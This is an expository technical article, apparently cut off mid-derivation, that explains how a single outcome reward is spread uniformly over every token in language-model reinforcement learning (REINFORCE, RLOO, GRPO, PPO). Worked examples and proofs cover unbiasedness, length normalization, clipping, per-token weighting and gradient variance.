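# Uniform per-token credit in outcome-rewarded language model training, and finer alternatives

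## How one reward for a whole answer becomes an update to every token

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behavior more probable. Developers apply it to large language models that can already predict text, chiefly to improve mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. Commonly, the model answers a question several times and each answer gets one score. Training then pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a good answer and pushes down the probability of every token in a bad one. Applying the same multiplier to all the tokens in an answer is called uniform credit. It leaves open the credit assignment problem, which is to determine which parts of the answer earned the score.

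### Text as a chain of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The *response* is all the generated text, including any reasoning before the final answer. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the response so far.

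Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this process as a Markov decision process, the field's standard formalism. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the *policy*, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model itself. Unlike in most games and robotics tasks, the next state is certain once the model has picked a token, because it is the old prefix plus that token. A researcher can also return to any earlier state by feeding its prefix in again.

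An *outcome reward* is a single score given to a whole response after it ends. To train its reasoning model R1 on mathematics, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared each final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions and sampled a group of 16 responses to each. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a response at roughly 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. A single reward may therefore have to guide the choice of tens of thousands of tokens.

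### From a score to an update

The basic recipe is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of a response, $s_t$ for the prefix just before token $t$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token. The update from one response is

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

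A small step in the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ makes token $y_t$ more probable after prefix $s_t$. The credit $c_t$ sets the size of the step, and a negative credit reverses it. The update has one term per token because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

In the simplest version, $c_t$ equals the outcome reward $R$ at every position. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this weighting causally coarse, and the first fix it describes is to credit each token only with the rewards that arrive after it. This changes nothing for outcome rewards, because the only reward arrives after all the tokens.

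Tokens that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. Per unit of credit, the push on a token's own raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01 and a token at 0.2 gets one of 0.8, so tokens that the model was already very likely to write barely change.

With rewards of 0 and 1 the plain version never pushes a wrong answer down, because its credit is zero. Developers therefore subtract a *baseline* $b$ and use $c_t = R - b$. A baseline that does not depend on the token under judgment leaves the average update unchanged, and a well-chosen one makes it less noisy. The natural choice is an estimate of how well the model does from here anyway, which brings in three definitions:

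$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, y_t], \qquad A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t).$$

The *value* $V$ of a prefix is the expected outcome reward if the current model continues from it. For a 0-or-1 reward, this is the probability that the final answer is correct. The *action value* $Q$ is the expected reward after the model also writes a particular next token. The *advantage* $A = Q - V$ is how much better that token does than the model's average from the same prefix. In practice, people also use "advantage" for whatever number multiplies the token's update, even if it is only a rough estimate of $A$.

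Since a token fixes the next prefix, $Q(s_t, y_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$, and a token's advantage is the change in the chance of success when the model writes it. If the model would finish correctly 40% of the time before a token and 70% after it, the token's advantage is 0.3. Over a whole response, these changes telescope to $R - V(x)$. If the model solves a problem half the time, the true advantages in a correct response sum to 0.5, and one token may account for nearly all of that. Uniform credit with a perfect baseline gives every token the full 0.5.

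*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated each reasoning step's advantage by comparing the chance of success before and after it, using part of MATH, a set of competition-level math problems. Most steps had little or no advantage. In one example response, a single step is decisive, and the model always finishes correctly after it.

### One advantage per response

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) both estimate the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for RLOO in language model training on the ground that only complete responses receive a real reward, so one may as well treat the whole response as a single action. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets

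$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. It subtracts the mean of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and sets the advantage of every token in response $i$ to the result:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

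Take an invented group of four responses to the question "What is 17 × 6?", where the right answer is 102.

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B: 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, total 108 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| C: 17 × 6 = 112 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| D: 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, no, 42, total 102 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |

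RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three rewards (0, 0 and 1) from response A's reward of 1, so A's advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Under GRPO, the group mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so A's advantage is (1 − 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1. Each method applies its value to every token of A, including digits and commas.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the RLOO advantage equals the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$; here that is 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3. Apart from this factor, GRPO's advantage differs only in being divided by the standard deviation, which matters most when nearly all the answers in a group get the same reward. With rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), RLOO gives the one success an advantage of 1, while GRPO gives it about 1.73. The division thus gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong,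 and some later variants omit it for that reason. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Other parts of GRPO affect individual tokens, but none of them depends on which tokens helped the answer. The original objective averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. It also clips large changes in token probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference model. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) sets the clipping and the penalty aside and proves that the advantage is the same at every position if the only reward comes at the end, there is no discounting, and the baseline comes from the group.

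### The critic, and why many developers dropped it

Early chat models were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gives each token its own credit instead of a uniform one. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the eventual reward from a prefix. Training minimizes the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the rewards that responses actually received. PPO then uses the predictions $\hat V$ in place of the unknown values, and a setting called $\lambda$ controls how much it relies on them. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit for a token before the last is $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, the change in predicted reward when that token is added. At $\lambda = 1$, it is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, which serves only as a baseline.

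One reason to drop the critic was to save memory, since the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed for the critic and its optimizer at 112 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that removing the critic frees close to half of a run's memory.

The other reason was accuracy. *DeepSeekMath* points out that a critic is hard to train to be right at every token when only the last token gets a reward. DeepSeek-AI adds that long reasoning makes this harder, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final result. In its comparison on MATH, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, did considerably worse than GRPO, and came close only with $\lambda = 1$. Ahmadian and colleagues saw the same tendency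 in training on human preferences, where reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. Both results favor ignoring the part of the critic's output that was meant to distinguish one token from the next. Yang and colleagues find that policy-gradient methods without a critic dominate practice as of 2026.

GRPO's success against PPO doesn't show whether accurate token-level credit would help, because these comparisons test uniform credit against only one source of finer credit, PPO's critic, which may have been inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues took prefixes from MATH solutions, sampled five possible next steps from each, and estimated the true value of every candidate by running 256 continuations from it. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five at close to the rate of chance. Yet it had looked well trained by explained variance, a standard measure of a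 critic's quality, with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. Predicting which problems will go well is apparently much easier than predicting which step helps.

### The complaint against uniform credit

The invented group above shows the problem with giving every token the same credit. Response D first gives 7 × 6 as 48, then corrects it. Its reward is 1, so the mistaken "48" gets the same +1 as the correction. Response B computes 10 × 6 = 60 correctly but then makes an error, and both steps get −1. Mishra and colleagues make the same point about padding. When one step in the middle earns the reward, the preamble and filler around it get equal credit.

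Comparing responses across the group partly corrects the misassigned credit. Leaving aside the adjustment for length, "60" receives +1, −1 and +1, for a net push of +1. The "48" that follows it in B and D receives −1 and +1, which cancel, while the "42" in A receives +1. This kind of averaging makes the uniform update correct in expectation. It worked here because three short responses happened to share a prefix. Responses of 20,000 tokens soon diverge, so cancellation requires many more samples.

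Uniform credit penalizes the correct steps in a wrong answer along with the mistakes. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 incorrect responses from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. To test whether such openings are useful, the paper sampled 32 responses to each of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, cut each wrong response off before its first error, and sampled 32 continuations from each remaining opening. At least one continuation succeeded on 8 problems where all 32 original responses had failed. This suggests that the openings are useful, but some of the successes may reflect only the extra attempts, since a problem could receive up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 original responses.

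The usual complaint also mixes two standards that can disagree, whether a step is correct and whether it raises the chance of a correct final answer. A true but unhelpful remark doesn't change that chance, so its advantage is zero. A false step that the model reliably corrects barely lowers it. Some methods for finer credit use the first standard and others use the second, so a result for one approach may not apply to the other.

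### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A derivation can show what an update equals on average, given its assumptions, but it does not predict what a particular network will do after several thousand noisy steps. Measurements of trained models can show how common a habit is, but they cannot isolate uniform credit as the cause, because the pretraining data and the scoring rule also shaped the models.

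Finding out what a credit rule causes takes a training experiment that changes the rule and holds everything else fixed. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this by replacing only PPO's advantage estimates and keeping its other settings. Such a result holds for the models and tasks they tried, and a better score does not prove that the new credits were accurate. Zhang insists that the output of a critic or a judging model is a prediction about a step, and that it counts as a measure of the step's effect only after someone has checked it, for instance against continuations from the same prefix.

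Finer credit also usually needs extra computation, for continuations or for a second model, and a developer could instead use that computation to generate more responses with uniform credit. A gain measured at an equal number of training steps may therefore shrink or vanish when total computation is equal. Only by holding total computation fixed can a developer find out whether the gain remains.

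## Proof that uniform credit is correct on average

Averaged over all the responses a model might write, uniform credit produces exactly the same update as the true advantages would. Mishra and colleagues conclude from the equal credit given to filler and decisive steps that GRPO assigns no credit within a response, which is true of any single response but not on average. The proof that the two updates are equal on average assumes that the reward arrives only at the end, that the current model wrote the responses, and that no other factor multiplies a token's update. Common implementations violate the last two assumptions.

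### The proof

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y),$$

summed over all possible responses $y$. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises expected reward fastest. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t g_t \Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

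Multiplying every token's gradient $g_t$ by the whole reward therefore gives $\nabla J$ on average, so the update is an *unbiased* estimate of $\nabla J$. This result is about the update as a whole and doesn't show which tokens the average update favors. We can find that by holding one prefix $s_t$ fixed.

The token gradients at a prefix average to zero. (Statisticians call $g_t$ the score, which has nothing to do with the grader's score.) Weighting each possible next token $v$ by its probability gives

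$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \sum_v \nabla \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose the model writes one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Per unit of credit, the common word's raw score rises by 0.1 when the model draws it and falls by 0.9 when the model draws the other. These changes cancel, as 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9.

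Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline depends only on the prefix. The baseline is already fixed when the model draws the token, so its average contribution is $b(s_t)$ times zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this out line by line in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The baseline can also change along the response, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this to reduce noise in *The Optimal Token Baseline*.

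The last ingredient is the average over continuations. Once the prefix and the token are both fixed, $g_t$ is fixed too, and only the reward still varies with what the model writes next. Its average is by definition the action value $Q(s_t, y_t)$. Replacing $R$ by $Q$ and then subtracting $V(s_t)$, which depends only on the prefix, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R\, g_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[Q(s_t,y_t)\, g_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[A(s_t,y_t)\, g_t \mid s_t].$$

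The equality holds at every prefix, so it holds for the sum over all positions. It also holds for $R - b$, the credit that training normally uses.

### An opening word and a method

Imagine a model that begins each answer with "Okay" or "Well", with equal probability. The opening has no effect on what follows. The model then picks method A or method B, again with equal probability. Method A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time. The model succeeds half the time overall, so the baseline is 0.5, and every token gets +0.5 in a correct response and −0.5 in a wrong one. After "Okay", four things can happen:

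| Method | Answer | Probability | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| A | wrong | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | right | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| B | wrong | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The average credit for "Okay" is 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.2 = 0, and the same holds for "Well". Method A's average credit is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, and method B's is −0.3. These are the true advantages, although no token received a credit of 0 or ±0.3 in any single response.

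When the model draws A, A's raw score rises by 0.5 per unit of credit, and when it draws B, A's raw score falls by 0.5 per unit. The expected change in A's raw score is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15. This equals the slope of the success rate with respect to A's raw score. If A has probability $p$, the success rate is $0.2 + 0.6p$, and $p$ changes by $p(1-p) = 0.25$ per unit of raw score, so the slope is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

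Without a baseline, the average credits would be 0.5 for each opening, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Every token would get positive credit on average, but the expected update would be the same. "Okay" and "Well" are alternatives for the same position, so equal credit for both cancels out. The update still shifts probability from B to A, because it depends only on the difference of 0.6 between their credits.

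### Why the average measures an effect

A word can be common in correct answers without helping to produce them. Suppose the model also writes either "Therefore" or "So" just before its final answer, and the choice doesn't affect the result. It writes "Therefore" 90% of the time after method A and 10% of the time after method B. Responses with "Therefore" are then correct 74% of the time, compared with 26% for those with "So". A learner that simply favored words found in correct answers would favor "Therefore".

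Uniform credit doesn't do this on average. After method A, both words get an average credit of +0.3, because 80% of those answers are correct whichever word the model writes. After method B, both get −0.3. The expected update depends only on differences in credit between words at the same prefix. Since the prefix already contains the method, the equal credits again cancel.

Each token is in effect a small randomized experiment. The software draws it at random with known probabilities, and given the prefix, nothing else that affects the answer influences the draw. The difference in average reward between two tokens after the same prefix is therefore the effect of writing one instead of the other. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) similarly treats whole texts sampled from a known distribution as a randomized experiment on how readers respond.

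This effect depends on how the current model continues. "Wait" may help a model that then checks its work and do nothing for one that doesn't. The effect is also measured in reward, so if a grader mistakenly rewards confident phrasing, that phrasing has a positive advantage. The zero for "Okay" includes only the push from its own position. All positions share one set of parameters, so a push toward method A can also change the probability of "Okay".

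### One action or thousands

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes RLOO and GRPO as methods for a bandit problem, because they treat a whole response as a single action. The researcher Eric Jang suggested on a podcast that treating each token as an action is noisier, with variance that grows with the square of the response's length.

Jang (2026) corrected this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. With a single reward at the end, the two versions give the same update for every sample, not just on average. They differ only if individual tokens also receive rewards. Then the single-action version also credits each token with rewards that arrived before it, which adds noise, so Jang now expects the token-by-token version to have lower variance. Variance can grow with the square of length in either version.

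Rewards from before token $t$ don't bias the update for that token. This is the central step in the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, from *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025). Suppose each token has an unknown true reward, and the response's score is the sum of these rewards. The prefix already fixes the rewards before token $t$, so they act as a baseline, and their contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Only the expected reward from token $t$ onward remains. The total score therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even when the individual rewards are unknown.

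He and colleagues conclude that GRPO and RLOO are capable of "token-level modeling", by which they mean that the gradient is unbiased. Response-level rewards are therefore enough to get the gradient right on average, but training may still be inefficient, because a method meets this definition however many responses it needs to identify the tokens that deserve credit. He and colleagues also derive a version that replaces $R$ with the average reward over continuations sampled after the token minus the average reward over continuations sampled before it, which directly estimates $Q - V$. They expect this version to train more smoothly than GRPO, provided that developers have the compute for the extra samples.

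The theorem also requires the response's score to include everything the developer cares about. If the developer wants to penalize a wrong step that the model later corrects, a 0-or-1 reward for the final answer omits that penalty, and averaging will not add it.

### Where implementations depart from the proof

GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which includes the reward of the response being scored, so the baseline depends on that response's tokens. RLOO leaves that reward out, so the proof covers it. For a group of $G$ responses, the reward minus the group mean equals RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. With 16 responses, the expected update therefore points in the right direction but is 15/16 of the right size. Li and colleagues call this a negligible bias that shrinks as the group grows. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows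 that the bias is exactly this constant factor, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

**Response length.** The original GRPO objective also divides each response's update by its number of tokens, $T$. We cannot treat $T$ as a constant at each prefix, because it depends on text the model has not yet written. However, $(R-b)/T$ is a score for the whole response, so the proof still holds with this score in place of the reward. Training therefore optimizes the average of $(R-b)/T$ instead of the average of $R$.

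With a baseline of 0.5, a correct answer gets a credit of 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000 tokens, while a wrong one gets −0.005 and −0.0005. This favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. In the example of the two opening words, suppose that every answer has 100 tokens, except that wrong answers starting with "Well" have 1,000. Both openings still succeed half the time. "Okay" now gets an average credit of zero, but "Well" gets 0.5 × 0.005 − 0.5 × 0.0005 = +0.00225. Training pushes the model toward "Well" only because wrong answers that start with it are longer.

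Liu and colleagues tested a correction, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a fixed constant instead of response length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on test problems. The comparison changed both normalizations at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Five open-source PPO implementations that they examined also divided by length, although PPO's published objective does not.

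*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses, because clipping leaves the correct responses dominant and answers get shorter. But balance between correct and wrong responses doesn't remove the preference for long wrong answers over short wrong ones. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that length weights also leave a net push on opening tokens shared by all responses in a group, whereas with equal weights the pushes would cancel. Shen and colleagues report that removing the normalizations reduces bias but increases variance.

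**Stale samples.** Sampling is slow, so developers often generate a large batch of responses and use it for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the responses. Even before that, the generation and training software may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

The exact correction multiplies the update by the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If the current model made each token 1% more likely, the ratio for a 1,000-token response would be about 21,000, and a few responses could dominate the update. PPO and GRPO therefore multiply each token's update by only that token's ratio.

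Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that token-level ratios are a first-order approximation to the exact correction, accurate only if the samples are fresh and the two pieces of software nearly agree. Han and Hu point out that these ratios correct the choice of token at each prefix, but the prefixes and continuations still come from the old model.

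Suppose the two opening words remain equally likely, but the model has since learned to pick method A 90% of the time after "Okay" and still picks it half the time after "Well". "Okay" now leads to success 74% of the time and "Well" 50% of the time. In the old samples, the two words have the same expected success rate, and the ratio for "Okay" is 1, so its expected credit stays at zero. The whole-response ratio would have accounted for the advantage of "Okay" because it includes the change in the choice of method.

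In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that training on fresh samples was most stable with the basic update plus a ratio correction. When they reused samples, they needed clipping to keep training stable.

*ProAS* (2026) derives the gradient of the clipped objective. On the first update from fresh samples, no token's probability has changed since sampling, so every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and all tokens in a response share one multiplier. On later updates from the same samples, clipping removes a token's update if its probability has already moved past a limit, typically 20%, in the direction its credit favors. A token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction keeps its update.

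Clipping can change a token's probability even when the token has no effect on reward. Suppose "Okay" has drifted from 50% to 65% since sampling, giving ratios of 1.3 for "Okay" and 0.7 for "Well". For "Okay", successes contribute nothing to the update and failures contribute 1.3 × (−0.5) = −0.65, for an average of −0.325. For "Well", failures contribute nothing and successes contribute 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, for an average of +0.175. The expected update therefore pulls "Okay" back toward its old probability, as clipping is meant to do, even though both words have a true advantage of zero.

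Han and Hu analyze a simpler version that multiplies each token's gradient by its clipped ratio. These weighted gradients no longer average to zero, and with a group-mean baseline the expected update gains an extra term. Han and Hu remove this term by subtracting the average weighted gradient at each prefix. Fontana and colleagues prove that momentum, the part of an update carried over from earlier steps, keeps moving the parameters beyond the clipping boundary even after the reward's gradient has vanished.

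Researchers have isolated the effect of clipping by replacing rewards with coin flips. Every true advantage is then zero, so without clipping the expected update on fresh samples is zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower limit makes the model's choices more varied and the upper limit less varied. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the upper limit's effect and conclude that it makes the model more confident without providing a useful learning signal.

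Some models nevertheless get better at mathematics when trained with random rewards, and the reason is disputed. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the difference must come partly from the starting model. Such gains don't contradict the proof, because noisy updates that average to zero still change a model, and its accuracy can have more room to rise than to fall.

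### What per-token weights do

Many proposals for finer credit keep the response's credit $R-b$ and multiply it by a weight $w_t$ at each token. Whether the weights change the expected update depends on what determines them.

If the weight depends only on the prefix, it is fixed before the model draws the token, and

$$\mathbb{E}[w(s_t)(R-b)\,g_t \mid s_t] = w(s_t)\,\mathbb{E}[A(s_t,y_t)\,g_t \mid s_t].$$

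A positive weight that is set before a token is drawn scales the expected update at that position without changing which tokens the update favors there. Token entropy is such a weight, because it is computed from the model's probabilities before the draw. These weights do change how much each position contributes to the update for the whole response. Since all positions share parameters, the combined update need not point exactly along $\nabla J$.

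A weight that depends on the sampled token is less safe, because the baseline no longer cancels. The effective credit becomes $w(s_t, y_t)\,(Q(s_t,y_t) - b)$. In the closing-words example, weighting each word by the negative logarithm of its probability makes surprising words count more. After method A, the weight is about 0.1 for "Therefore" and 2.3 for "So". Since 80% of these answers are correct and the baseline is 0.5, both words have an average credit of +0.3 before weighting. The weighted credits are about 0.03 and 0.69, so training pushes the model toward "So", even though the choice of word doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. A baseline of 0.8 at that prefix would prevent this, but GRPO uses one baseline for the whole response. Even with the right baseline, a large weight can give a slightly useful token more credit than a more useful one.

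*ARCA* (2026) groups log-probability weights with entropy weights because both are available at sampling time and keep the training on-policy, meaning it uses the current model's own samples. But on-policy training can still be biased, and only the entropy is known before the token is drawn. *ARCA* also makes the weights in a response sum to 1, so even an entropy weight depends on the tokens that follow.

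When later text affects the weight, the average credit for a token becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[w_t(R-b) \mid s_t,y_t] = \bar w_t\,(Q(s_t,y_t)-b) + \mathrm{Cov}(w_t, R \mid s_t, y_t),$$

where $\bar w_t$ is the average weight given the prefix and the token. The covariance is positive if the token tends to get a larger weight in responses that succeed. Suppose "Well" gets a weight of 1.5 in correct answers and 0.5 in wrong ones, while "Okay" always gets 1. The average credit for "Well" is 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25, nearly as much as for the better method, although the word has no effect.

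Random token weights leave the expected update unchanged if they average 1 and are unrelated to the text. *PS-PPO* (2026) saves computation by cutting responses off at random points and training only on the tokens before the cut. A token that is kept a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is kept, so its average weight is 1 whatever the response contains.

Requiring the weights to average 1 within each response is a much weaker condition. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this and describes it as preserving the gradient's scale while only redistributing credit among tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) also keeps every weight positive, which preserves the sign of the credit within each response. Neither condition preserves the sign of a token's average credit across responses,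 as the "Well" example shows. Such weights may still improve training if they reduce noise more than they add bias, but this has to be tested experimentally.

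## How noisy uniform credit is

A training step samples only a few hundred of the responses the model could write, so a token's average credit is its true advantage plus noise. Most of the noise comes from the other tokens in the same responses.

### The ideal credit

The ideal credit for a token is its true advantage, the change in value it causes. Over a whole response, these changes add up to $R - V(x)$ because the values in between cancel.

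In the example of the two opening words, the model succeeds half the time overall, 80% of the time with method A and 20% with method B. If we treat everything after the choice of method as one step, the ideal credits are:

| Response | Opening word | Method | Rest of the answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, right | 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Method A, wrong | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Method B, right | 0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
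| Method B, wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Uniform credit with a perfect baseline gives every token the number in the last column. A token's credit is therefore its own advantage plus those of all the other tokens in the response.

Long answers hurt uniform credit because they add noise around the decisive token. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead treats $R - V(x)$ as a budget for a credit scheme to divide among the tokens, and argues that if only $k$ of $T$ tokens matter, uniform credit weakens the signal at those tokens by a factor of $k/T$. This is misleading, because Method A's average credit is +0.3 whether the answer has ten tokens or ten thousand. The original GRPO objective does divide by length, but among answers of equal length that shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

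### How many occurrences it takes

A token's advantage averages zero given the prefix, by the definition of value. Advantages at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the reward. In the example, the opening word contributes 0, the choice of method 0.3² = 0.09, and the rest of the answer 0.16, for a total of 0.25.

The credit for the opening word has all of that variance. "Okay" should receive 0 but instead receives +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability each time. After $n$ occurrences, the standard error of its average credit is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.18 after 8 occurrences, about the number in a group of 16 responses. In 29% of such groups, the average credit for "Okay" would be at least 0.25 away from zero, nearly as far as the average credit for a method that matters. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes $(0.5/0.03)^2 \approx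 278$ occurrences.

Method A is easier to detect. Its credit averages +0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so after 8 occurrences the average is about twice its standard error. The required number of occurrences scales with the inverse square of the effect. A token with a true advantage of 0.03, a tenth of method A's, must occur about 1,100 times before its average credit is twice its standard error.

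This noise matters less when a choice recurs often. A DeepSeek-R1 training step had 512 responses across 32 questions. If half of the responses began with "Okay" and every question were as hard as the one in the example, a single training step would give 256 occurrences and a standard error of 0.03. An algebraic step that occurs in one response to one question gives only one sample, and it benefits from averaging only to the extent that the network treats it like similar steps elsewhere. Most reasoning steps are probably closer in effect to "Okay" than to method A, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most had little or no advantage.

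A baseline removes some of the noise. Without one, the credit for "Okay" is 1 or 0, and the variance of the push on its raw score is 0.125. A baseline of 0.5 halves this variance. On a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth of what it would be without a baseline.

A baseline that depends on the prefix makes the credit for later tokens less noisy. For example, the closing words "Therefore" and "So" don't affect the result, but after method A their credit has a mean square of 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. With a baseline of 0.8, the value at that prefix, the mean square falls to 0.16. The reduction of 0.09 is exactly the variance that came from the choice of method. No baseline can remove the remaining 0.16, because it comes from what the model writes later. Removing it requires an estimate of the value just after the token, from a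 critic or from continuations.

Small random changes in a token's probability can also accumulate. If "Okay" becomes more common by chance, the expected update does not reverse the increase, because the token's true advantage is still zero.

### How noise grows with length

In his erratum, Jang explains where his claim of quadratic growth came from. The update is the reward times a sum of $T$ token gradients, and the variance of that sum contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ pairwise covariances. In what he calls the worst case, every pair would have a positive covariance of similar size, and the total would grow with the square of the length.

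On fresh samples, the token gradients themselves are uncorrelated. For positions $i < j$, fixing the prefix at $j$ also fixes $g_i$, while $g_j$ still averages zero, so the product $g_i \cdot g_j$ averages zero too. *OPPO* describes these gradients as correlated across positions, which is wrong for fresh samples. They need not be independent, however, because an early token can change how uncertain the model is later. Without the reward, the variance of the sum grows only linearly with the number of tokens, if the typical size of a token's gradient stays the same.

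The reward can correlate two positions' contributions to the update, even when their tokens are sampled independently. Suppose one parameter governs two independent choices between "yes" and "no", each equally likely, and a response earns 1 if the two words match and 0 otherwise. In a rewarded response, each "yes" raises the parameter by 1/2 and each "no" lowers it by 1/2. Since the words match in every rewarded response, the two contributions always have the same sign. The variance of the total update is 0.5, twice the sum of the variances of the two contributions.

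Yet the total can't grow quadratically if the reward stays between 0 and 1. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove this for the plain estimator. Since $R^2 \le 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|R\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2 \;\le\; CT,$$

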